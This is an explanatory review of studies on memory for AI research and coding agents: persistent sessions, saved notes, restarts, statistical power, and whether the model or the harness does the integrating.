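- Two families of prediction tasks on ordinary tables, such as credit records.

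Qin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3, each in a standard coding harness. The persistent agent resumed the same session and folder. It therefore kept its conversation as well as its files, so the comparison covers more than external memory. The first task of each sequence has no history, which leaves 32 tasks per agent for the comparison.

To combine different kinds of task, Qin and colleagues convert every result to a scale on which higher is better and 100 is perfect. A forecasting error of 0.5, for example, becomes 100 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67 points. They then compare the agent's first valid solution, its final solution and its search efficiency, which they calculate as follows:

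```
U = (1/B) · ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt
```

B is the time allowed, and best(t) is the highest hidden score among the solutions submitted by time t. Before the first valid solution, best(t) is zero. U is therefore the average of best(t) over the whole task.

Suppose two agents each submit a single solution worth 80 points, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15. The faster agent scores 80 × 24/30 = 64, and the slower one 80 × 15/30 = 40. The faster agent scores 24 points more, although the solutions are equally good.

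| Agent | Final score, reset | Gain in first solution | Gain in search efficiency | Gain in final score | Tasks where persistence won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 67% |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 52% |

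Persistence made all five agents more efficient. If it had no effect, all five would still show a gain about one time in 32. The size of the smaller gains is uncertain, because most comparisons used a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6-Sol comparison three times, its efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the gain itself.

### A lead that disappears

The persistent agents' advantage shrank over the course of a task. Their best solution was ahead by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through, 15.7 at halfway, 6.5 at three-quarters and 1.2 at the deadline, when only Kimi and Sonnet were still ahead.

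Most of this early lead came from submitting a valid solution sooner. Kimi took 9.5 minutes to reach its first valid solution in the persistent runs and 18.7 in the reset runs. At its usual score of about 73, the 9.2-minute difference accounts for 9.2/30 × 73, or about 22 points, which is roughly its whole efficiency gain. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at each run's first valid solution, Sonnet still gained 6.6 points from persistence, and the other agents' gains were within 1.5 points of zero. When they also subtracted the score of the first solution, the gain was negative for every agent. Persistence helped the agents start sooner, and helped Sonnet start with a better solution, but it did not make them improve faster afterwards.

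Sonnet's gain of 7.6 points in final score is the main exception, and it depends heavily on two families. Sonnet gained 41.2 points on finding formulas and 18.5 on energy forecasting, but an average of 1.2 on the other seven families. The share of tasks that each persistent agent won is also weak evidence of a better final result. If coin flips decided 32 tasks, the share would fall between about 33% and 67% in 95% of cases, and all five agents' shares are in that range.

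On one synthetic family, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task. With more time, persistence improved efficiency and final score less, but improved the first solution more. A reset agent with an hour can rediscover much of what the persistent agent already knew, but the persistent agent has also had more time to learn on earlier tasks.

The effect of a longer history is less clear. For all agents except Sonnet, the efficiency advantage on the synthetic families was larger on every later task than on the first. But when GPT-5.4 attempted a weather forecasting task after six earlier tasks, its efficiency was 31 points lower than with a fresh start. After two earlier tasks, it was only 2 points lower. Each history length was tested in one run, so the difference could be due to chance, but rereading a long conversation also leaves an agent less time for new experiments.

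### Notes without the conversation

In a second experiment, Qin and colleagues started every task with a fresh session and let information pass only through insight cards, which are short summaries the agent writes of its earlier experiments. Each card is similar to a well-kept research log and contains a claim, the evidence for it, a confidence level, the conditions under which it should hold, recommended actions and signs that it has failed.

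The experiment used the energy forecasting family of tasks. One group of agents received cards from earlier tasks in that family, another received cards from an unrelated family, and a third received none. If agents benefit from the content of their notes, the related cards should help more than the unrelated ones. The table compares final scores with those of agents that had no history. The persistent-session column comes from the first experiment, which had its own reset runs.

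| Agent | Persistent session | Related cards | Unrelated cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +18.5 | +14.7 | +14.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.6 | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −3.9 | +0.3 | +3.5 |
| Opus 5 | −6.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards helped as much as related ones. This may be because the unrelated cards were still about forecasting. In one published example they described weekly health data and daily exchange rates, so they may have contained general advice that also applies to energy data. Alternatively, the agents without cards may have had an unlucky run. Both kinds of card are compared with those agents' scores, so a bad run would increase the apparent benefit of both equally.

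Compared with unrelated cards, related cards improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points for Opus and both GPT models but lowered their search efficiency. For Sonnet, related cards weakened the first solution but raised search efficiency by 25.6 points. These differences are hard to interpret because each agent had only four scored tasks.

The cards did at least as well as the persistent session for three of the four agents, which suggests that an agent doesn't need its old conversation to benefit from earlier work. Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the conversation worked better on six other kinds of task, including database queries and sales forecasts. Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement when it kept the whole conversation and 18.2% when it kept a notepad. In the LabBook ablation, by contrast, the full history did worse than selective queries. The best choice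 probably depends on how long the history is and how much of it applies to the next task.

### How earlier experience misled the agents

The individual runs show why related notes can help at the start without improving the final result. In one solar power task, GPT's cards recommended a forecast based on a pattern that repeats every 96 steps. The agent tested this recommendation against the new data, found that the pattern repeated about every 288 steps, and adjusted the method. Its first forecast had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for the agent with unrelated cards.

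Sonnet was less careful on another energy task, where related cards saved it time but led it to a worse model. The 21 cards described what appeared to be the same dataset and named a type of model that had worked best. Sonnet built a model of that type after 9 minutes and finished with an error of 0.588. With unrelated cards, it took 21 minutes to produce its first valid model but tried a wider range of ideas and finished with an error of 0.543. With no cards, its error was 0.538.

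Opus turned a sensible lesson into too strong a rule. In its first task from a set of data science competitions, it started a large experiment before saving any solution, and the deadline passed with nothing submitted. It then wrote a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes. On a later task it followed the rule, trained a simple model on part of the data and made only two valid submissions. The reset agent made eight and scored 0.998 on the competition's metric, compared with 0.978 for the agent with the rule. Other jobs were sharing the computer, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. A better rule would have covered what to do after saving a first solution.

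In two other cases, memory worked but the agent then made a poor choice. GPT-5.6-Sol reused its earlier forecasting code and in under five minutes found a good model, with an error of 0.545 on the hidden data. It kept adjusting the model to improve its score on the development data, and its final choice had an error of 1.049 on the hidden data. Kimi found the right basic structure for a formula within eight minutes, then added terms until the formula fit the development data almost perfectly. On the hidden data, the final formula did worse than simply predicting the average. Both agents had found a better solution earlier in the run, but the later one scored better on the development data.

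### What agents save when nobody asks

Persistent agents in Continual AutoResearch keep everything automatically, but in most long projects the agent has to decide what to save. Lenton and colleagues tested how well agents do this on ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The puzzles require no machine learning, so the results concern note-keeping in general.

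Each agent worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Every rule came up eight times, with a new grid each time and other puzzles in between. For each puzzle, the agent could request up to eight examples of the rule and submit up to eight wrong answers, losing one point for each. It lost all 16 points if it didn't solve the puzzle. Each puzzle began in a new conversation, and agents were told in the instructions that the tasks would return. An agent that had saved a rule could solve the next puzzle of that type without losing points.

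Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in the prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw harnesses. The table shows how much of the 16-point budget the agents saved by keeping their state instead of having it wiped before each puzzle. The ranges cover three levels of reasoning effort.

| Harness | No request to save | Asked to save anything useful | Told to keep one program per rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
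| prime-agent | −1.0% to −0.2% | 6.3% to 7.4% | 10.1% to 12.2% |
| hermes-agent | −3.2% to 1.7% | −2.7% to 8.0% | 7.6% to 13.3% |
| openclaw | 0.1% to 0.8% | 1.1% to 2.8% | 7.8% to 13.1% |

Without detailed instructions, the agents saved almost nothing. The last column shows results for agents instructed to write a Python program for each rule, test it on the examples, save it and run it first when the rule returned. The wiped agents received the same instructions, which helped even without memory. In prime-agent, the instructions alone saved 2.4% to 5.0% of the budget, and a comparison with wiped agents that lacked them would have credited that saving to the stored programs.

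The three harnesses failed for different reasons. In prime-agent, a note lasts beyond the session only if the agent marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions. In hermes-agent, the model loaded its notes almost every time a rule returned, but they mostly contained general advice. In openclaw, the agent wrote dozens of notes about particular rules when asked to save, but it read the relevant note only once in the 329 times a rule returned. Its instructions covered saving notes but not looking for them, while the instructions for keeping programs specified the folder to check.

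Another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote good notes but often wasn't shown the one it needed. It saved at least one entry for each of the 25 rules, but prime-agent displayed only six entries at the start of a puzzle and chose them before it knew which rule the puzzle used. Rules with a saved entry returned 154 times, and the right entry was displayed 40 times. The agent used 10.6% of its budget when the right entry was displayed and 23.7% when it wasn't. Looking up notes by the puzzle's identifier would have avoided the problem.

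Reading was also the main obstacle for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. On a test with new grids for the same rules, where GLM wrote Qwen's programs and both models had the detailed instructions, Qwen spent 34% less than it did with its memory wiped. The saving rose to 64% when Lenton and colleagues put all 71 saved files, about 89,000 tokens, directly into Qwen's prompt.

These savings depended on old rules coming back. On 100 new rules, the stored notes and programs saved little or nothing for any model. Even when GLM received the 131 basic functions from which the old rules were built, it used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten and spent no less. Training Qwen's weights on GLM's responses, however, reduced Qwen's spending on new rules by 29%. A research agent reuses its data loader and training loop in almost every experiment, so it should gain from saving them as working code, but saved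 code should help less with its next hypothesis, which is more like a new rule.

### Information that an agent can't rediscover

A restart hurts performance much more when a task depends on past events. *AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,240 simulated spacecraft tasks. The agent reads 30 turns of mission history and then carries out a task, either in the same session or in a new one. This comparison isolates the effect of a restart, although the tasks are not research tasks.

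In one pair of tasks, the agent has to put away a supply hose. It must disconnect the hose first if the history shows that it was connected, but can put it away directly if the history contains only a plan to connect it. The request is identical in both cases, so an agent without the history can only guess.

| Memory | Score in the same session | Score after a restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.1 | 21.1 |
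| Search of the stored text | 88.6 | 59.4 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and updates them | 87.6 | 75.7 |

Without external memory, scores fell by 62 points after a restart. Mem0 recovered 88% of that loss and text search recovered 62%. Within a single session, the two systems performed about equally well, so a test without a restart would not have shown the difference.

In Continual AutoResearch, by contrast, a fresh agent has the whole dataset and can repeat any analysis it needs. This probably explains why the persistent agents lost their lead within 30 minutes. A long research project involves both kinds of information. A new session can find a good learning rate again with some extra work, but it can't tell from the code that a human ruled out a dataset for legal reasons.

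Wu and colleagues also found that some kinds of information survived a restart better than others. In tests with longer histories, Mem0, text search and a third system all scored above 73 on reusing earlier results, but none scored above 50 on tracking equipment through several operations or above 41 on reserving energy for later tasks. If research agents have the same weakness, their notes need to give more attention to unfinished work and commitments than to past results.

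### Gains that vanished on repetition

Small tests of memory can be misleading. *GitOfThoughts* first compared its git-based memory with several other kinds on 40 difficult science questions. The agent answered 57.5% correctly without memory and 72.5% with the git version. The 15-point gain was a difference of six questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to +32.5 points. Before reporting it as a finding, the researchers repeated the test with 98 questions, and the gain fell to one point, or one question.

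The results for the other kinds of memory also reversed. A plain text file went from 7.5 points worse than no memory to 5.1 points better, and a database searched by meaning went from 5 points better to 9.2 points worse. In a larger test on 500 mathematics problems, none of the memories had a clear effect, but having the model answer five times and take the most common answer raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

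Memory did help when it contained a near-copy of the problem. With an identical or reworded problem in memory, a small model's accuracy rose by 12 to 13.5 points, and a larger model's by 22.5 to 28.5. A solved problem that used the same method with different numbers did not measurably help either model. Similarly, in Continual-ARC, saved programs helped with old rules but not with new ones. The models in both studies were fairly small or inexpensive, so frontier models may benefit more from a related example.

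In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested a memory aid for Gemma 4 31B, a small model by current standards, on real coding tasks. After each compaction, the harness showed the agent its helper's latest finding again. Renor preregistered the analysis and ran each task with and without this reminder.

| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | +8.3 points |
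| Next 50 | 18 | 23 | −10.0 points |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 point |

The reminder would have looked promising if Renor had stopped after 48 tasks. The agent could also write its own notes, but did so in only 6 of the first 48 runs with the reminder. The added text and tools took up about 2,000 tokens of every request in a small context window, and on one of the computers the number of compactions rose from 23 to 45. The reminder was meant to reduce the harm from compaction, but it may have made compaction more frequent.

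### How many pairs a test needs

To measure the noise, Renor ran the first 48 tasks twice without the reminder. Nine of them, or 19%, were solved in one run but not the other. This rate can be used to estimate how large a real effect must be for a test to detect it.

Only tasks with different outcomes in the two runs affect the measured difference. If a share q of n pairs differ, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(q/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For Renor's 98 pairs, this gives:

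```
standard error    = √(0.1875 / 98)        = 0.044
detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.044           = 0.12, or 12 points
pairs for 5 points = 0.1875 × (2.8/0.05)² = 588
```

So 98 pairs are enough to reliably detect an effect of about 12 points. Detecting 5 points takes roughly 600 pairs, and detecting 2 points would take about 3,700. The formula is approximate, but it agrees well with an exact calculation in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison of harnesses in which 14% of outcomes differed between runs. There, 447 tasks were enough to detect 5.2 points, compared with 5.0 by the formula.

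Researchers can also repeat the same tasks and average the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point about 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar estimate for methods that automatically improve an agent's harness. The median advantage reported in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 points, which takes 5 runs per method to detect on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on a set of command-line tasks.

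By this standard, most of the evidence on research memory is weak. The ablation of the ten specialist agents' shared record and the LabBook ablation each had one run per version, as did most of the comparisons in Continual AutoResearch. Single runs can still reveal large effects, but they provide little evidence about differences of a few points.

Better tests are feasible for short tasks. With 30-minute tasks, 588 pairs would take 588 hours of agent time, which researchers can spread over many machines. Long projects are much harder to test. Five pairs of projects like Safdar and Saadeldin's would use about 24,000 GPU-hours, and even if the agent with memory did better in all five, a standard sign test would give p = 0.06.

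## Whether the integrating is done by the model or by the tooling

Integration means joining the steps of a project so that the experiments follow from the plan and support the conclusions, and each new experiment takes account of the earlier ones. No single session of a long project contains all the steps, so people disagree about whether the model or the tooling does the integrating.

One position is that the tooling does most of the integrating. A model on its own can't connect experiment 12 with experiment 60 if a session ended in between. The harness makes the connection possible by loading the progress file, showing past results and blocking runs that break a rule. On this view, the tooling keeps the project coherent, because the files grow while the model's weights stay the same. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) describes an agent's capability as the sum of its model, harness,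 memory, environment and evolution, and points to early studies in which an average-sized model with a good harness and memory did much better than a larger one without them. Safdar and Saadeldin also concluded from their ten-week project that workflow mattered as much as the model's capability.

The opposing position is that the tooling only stores and delivers text. A log may record that Mixup hurt a small model, but the model reading the log has to notice that this result matters for a plan involving a larger one. The model also decides whether to write the entry and whether to look it up. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date as models improve. It recommends giving the model general tools, such as a shell and a file editor, and letting it choose what to keep.

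Ablations can't settle whether the model or the tooling does the integrating. Ning and colleagues' agents made less progress without their shared record, which shows that the record helped one model, but not whether a better model would have needed it less or used it more.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar question in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as biological memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, and that the notebook is part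 of his mind.

The argument depends on how Otto uses his notebook. Clark and Chalmers give four conditions, although they doubt that the last one is necessary.

| Condition | Do agents' notes meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant | Depends on the model and the harness |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes for files the harness loads, less so for notes the agent must search for |
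| Otto automatically accepts what he reads | Often |
| Otto accepted the information earlier, and wrote it down for that reason | Only partly, since many notes are guesses or come from another agent |

A good research agent should not meet the third condition, which is automatically accepting what its notes say. The address in Otto's notebook is probably right, but a note that "this method doesn't scale" may be the result of a bug, and an agent that accepts it without checking may abandon a good method.

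If an agent's notes did meet the conditions, the two positions would be closer than they seem, because the files would be part of the agent. But the argument is about stored beliefs, and integration also requires reasoning from them, as when Otto has to work out how to get to 53rd Street. Knowing whether the files count as part of a mind also doesn't help a developer decide whether to spend money on better files or a better model.

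### A test with two models

Researchers can address the developer's question by giving the same tasks to a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without memory, and comparing how much memory improves each model's score.

```
interaction = stronger model's gain − weaker model's gain
```

Here are three invented results on a test with a maximum of 100 points:

| Weaker model, without → with | Stronger model, without → with | Gains, weaker and stronger | Interaction |
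| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 → 50 | 60 → 65 | 20 and 5 | −15 |
| 30 → 40 | 60 → 70 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| 30 → 35 | 60 → 80 | 5 and 20 | +15 |

A negative interaction suggests that the memory supplies something the weaker model lacks and the stronger one mostly doesn't need, which favors the tooling position. A positive interaction suggests that using the memory well takes skill, which favors the model position. An interaction of zero suggests that the model and the memory contribute separately.

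The comparison Red Hat mentions can't distinguish these cases because it includes only a weaker model with memory and a stronger one without it. It leaves out the weaker model's score without memory and the stronger model's score with it. If the weaker model scores 65 with memory and the stronger one scores 60 without, memory could still help either model more than the other.

A ceiling on scores can also distort the interaction. Suppose memory raises the weaker model's score from 50 to 75 and the stronger model's from 90 to 98. The interaction is 8 − 25 = −17, but the stronger model could have gained at most 10 points. Memory removed 80% of the stronger model's errors and 50% of the weaker model's, so by that measure the stronger model benefited more. Harder tasks would leave both models room to improve. But if the tasks are so hard that the weaker model can't write a working training script,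 no notebook will help it, and the interaction will tend to be positive for that reason alone.

The test also needs many runs, because it compares two uncertain gains. Detecting a 5-point difference between the gains takes about 2,350 pairs of runs at the noise level Renor measured, four times as many as detecting a 5-point gain for one model.

Researchers must also decide who writes the notes. If each model keeps its own, the interaction reflects both how well the models write notes and how well they read them. Giving both models the same finished notes would isolate the effect of reading skill.

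### The same folder, different models

In November 2026, Anthropic reported the closest approach to this test, giving several Claude models the same kind of memory folder. 机器之心 describes one of the tasks, from Asawa and colleagues' Continual Learning Bench. Claude has to answer a series of questions by querying a database. After answering each question, it learns the correct answer and can write a note for later. Every question starts in a new session, and only the folder carries over.

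To learn from a mistake, the agent has to record it, propose a cause, test that explanation and turn the result into a rule. The models differed in how many of these steps they completed.

| Model | What it kept in the folder |
| --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document, with facts marked as checked or unconfirmed |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections to wrong ones |
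| Opus 5 | Rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering later questions |

The benefit from memory grew with newer models up to Opus 5, so the interaction between model and memory is positive from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained slightly less than Opus 5 because they scored about the same with memory and slightly higher without it. They may have been close to the most that notes can contribute on this task.

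A simple instruction fixed part of Sonnet 4.6's disadvantage. Without a reminder, it read its notes less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes first and test its explanations, its score nearly doubled. A harness can add that instruction to every prompt, so tooling can replace some of newer models' skill.

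Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one summary file, and had earned four badges.

Playing Pokémon, Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character. These notes kept going out of date, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. It once started a fourth "main" folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game. Fable 5 recorded only what it couldn't look up again in the game, such as plans, routes and tested rules. After failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, it wrote a rule to change the timing of its button presses after three failures. A research agent could do the same by leaving scores to the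 tracker and writing down its reasons and plans.

The content of a model's files matters more than their number. In a separate comparison Anthropic published in April, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files after 14,000 steps and was still in the second town. It had mostly copied what characters told it, and two of its files contained nearly the same facts about caterpillars. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, including one that listed lessons from its own failures.

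Neither game comparison includes runs without a folder, so neither can show whether the folder helps one model more than another. Fable 5 may be better at the game, and its tidy notes may reflect that ability as much as they contribute to its progress.

A test of web search comes closer. Anthropic gave three models the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, which asks questions whose answers are hard to find online. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The larger budget helped Opus 4.5 but not Sonnet 4.5, so this is again a positive interaction. The blog monkfrom.earth reports another from Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, in which the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8. A ceiling can't explain these results, since it would reduce the stronger model's gain.

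In Continual AutoResearch, persistence improved Sonnet 4.6's search efficiency much more than that of the stronger Opus 5. The benefit came mostly from starting faster, and a stronger model can rebuild a data loader quickly without help. In the database task, by contrast, an agent's notes were not much use until it had worked out a general rule from its mistakes.

Model strength can also have opposite effects on how useful different parts of the same memory system are. In Kumar's tests, the stronger models did better at searching the log but gained nothing from dreaming, so a stronger model may need less help integrating its records while benefiting more from having them.

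### Agents that build their own memory

The line between model and tooling is harder to draw when the model writes the tooling. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with a simple program built around a fixed language model, with a shell and a file-editing tool. One part of the program solves tasks, and another, the meta agent, rewrites the program, including its own code. The researchers told the meta agent to modify any part of the code but did not ask for a memory.

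The agent worked on two kinds of task: predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper, and designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot. It wrote its own performance tracker, which compares the average score of recent versions with that of earlier ones, and built a persistent memory for its conclusions and plans. In one memory entry, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced but less accurate, and proposed combining their strengths. A tracker could have stored both sets of scores, but the model had to work out what to do about them. Twenty minutes later, the agent recorded that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%.

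Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with a part removed. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Complete system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent can't change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive of earlier versions | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The archive is part of the fixed harness, and the changes to the meta agent come from the model. The system did much worse without either one, so the result supports both positions. The contrast on paper review is smaller than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format.

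The improved meta agent also helped on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In 50 attempts it produced an agent that scored 0.62 points higher than the starting one, while the original meta agent produced no improvement. After reading the code, Zhang and colleagues attributed the gain partly to the tracker and the memory. They did not test a version with only the memory removed, so its share of the gain is unknown.

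*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent revise its harness while it searches for better programs. The agent makes a batch of attempts, examines the results, and can then change how it selects programs, instructs its helpers or uses its memory. It keeps its full history through every change. On 21 tasks, the agent made its first revision after a median of four attempts, and it revised its memory on all 21.

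One revision solved a problem familiar from research logs. The agent was packing 26 circles into a square, using programs that search until their time runs out. Rerunning the best program didn't reproduce its best arrangement, because the result depended on how far the search got. After 17 attempts without progress, the agent began storing the arrangement itself as numbers, and then improved on it. Two competing systems still found slightly better packings.

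Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other search harnesses on ten programming contest problems. All four ran mainly on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with up to 100 attempts per problem.

| Harness | Average score | Gain over the starting programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvolve | 1,922.6 | 47.2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2,007.7 | 132.3 |
| EvoX | 2,056.3 | 180.9 |
| Organon | 2,478.6 | 603.2 |

With nearly the same model, the best harness gained almost 13 times as much as the worst, which is strong evidence that tooling matters. But Organon differs from the other harnesses mainly in giving the model control over the tooling, so the model's judgment also contributes to the gain. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the revisions separately, and call for repeated runs and ablations. Running Organon with a weaker model would also be informative, since a model with poor judgment could make its own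 harness worse. On one problem, the agent's rule for keeping programs was backwards, so it kept the five weakest. It later found the mistake and recovered a discarded program, which became an ancestor of the eventual winner.

### Training a model to use its files

Another way to separate the two contributions is to keep the tooling fixed and train the model. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* did this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on shopping, coding, web research and machine learning tasks. The model could save files in a workspace and read them after its context was replaced.

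| Agent | Average success | Success on machine learning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, with files | 17.4% | 10.2% |
| Untrained, with Mem0 | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Untrained, with Letta Code | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| Trained, with files | 54.4% | 38.3% |

Switching to a specialized memory system raised the untrained model's average by at most 2.3 points, while training raised it by 37, so storage was clearly not this model's main obstacle.

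But the training also taught the model how to do the tasks. More than half of the average gain came from shopping, where success rose from 11.6% to 97.1%. A model trained with only one file to hand over its work reached 41.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not require wider use of files.

A more direct test of the notes was to blank the trained model's saved files the first time its context was replaced. This lowered average success by 14.1 points, so the model was relying on what it had written. Replacing the files with notes from a different task lowered average success by 11.5 points.

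The form of the memory mattered too. The researchers trained another copy of the model with six special memory tools in place of files. That copy tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses, and its average success was 25.3%. Even before training, the model was more likely to produce ordinary file commands than special tool calls, presumably because its original training data contained many more file commands. All of these results come from memory within a single task and models with at most 9 billion parameters.

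In Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), one agent writes the notes and the trained model only reads them. Engram, a company that sells agent memory, kept the notes and harness fixed during training and tested the models on questions about a simulated law firm, a simulated retailer and Engram's own documents. Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 points. The trained models also did better than frontier models with the same notes, which suggests that skill at using notes is partly separate from general ability. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at answering this kind of question.

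### Comparing, upgrading and correcting agents

A research score measures a model and its harness together. If one laboratory tests its model in Organon and another uses OpenEvolve, readers can learn little about the models from the difference in their scores. A useful report would name the harness and describe what was in the memory at the start. Even a ranking of models within one harness may not hold in another, because models have different strengths. Letta's *Evaluating memory in production agents* found that Kimi-K3 was better at repairing its memory than at drawing lasting lessons from experience, so it might do well in a harness that writes the lessons for it.

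A tool that helps one model may be useless to the next, as Anthropic's context resets were, or even hinder it. When Anthropic told the models in the database task to record only their failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having a memory. That rule stops a strong model from recording what worked. The instruction to read notes first made a large difference to Sonnet 4.6 but would probably make little to Sonnet 5, which usually reads them anyway. After changing models, developers should test the old instructions again, for example by removing one at a time on a set of short tasks.

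Changing models mid-project is also a problem, because the new model inherits the old one's notes. If the old model kept 413 files, the new one has to sort through them or start again from the run records.

An advantage of written memory is that people can inspect and correct it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a system in which people can read and edit each note directly, and every change creates a permanent version that they can restore. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, an audit log also records which agent and session a note came from. These records help people find the source of an error, but someone first has to notice that a note is wrong.

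In the Pokémon tests, a mountain lay between Claude and the next city, and Claude wrongly noted that a building near the entrance was on the far side. When it left the building, it recorded the mountain as finished, so a person checking the notes would have seen a completed task. Claude then fell back down the same slope three times and gave up without reaching the city. Anthropic separately ran a dreaming process that compared the notes with the transcript, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude went back to the mountain and reached the city. In a research project, a similar process would have to check the notes against the run records and session transcripts.

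Correcting the notes also doesn't change how the model uses them. After edits to the notes totaling 23 million tokens, Engram's trained model was still more accurate than the untrained one, which suggests it had learned general strategies for choosing and checking notes. Those strategies are in the model's weights, so people can't read or edit them as they can a file.
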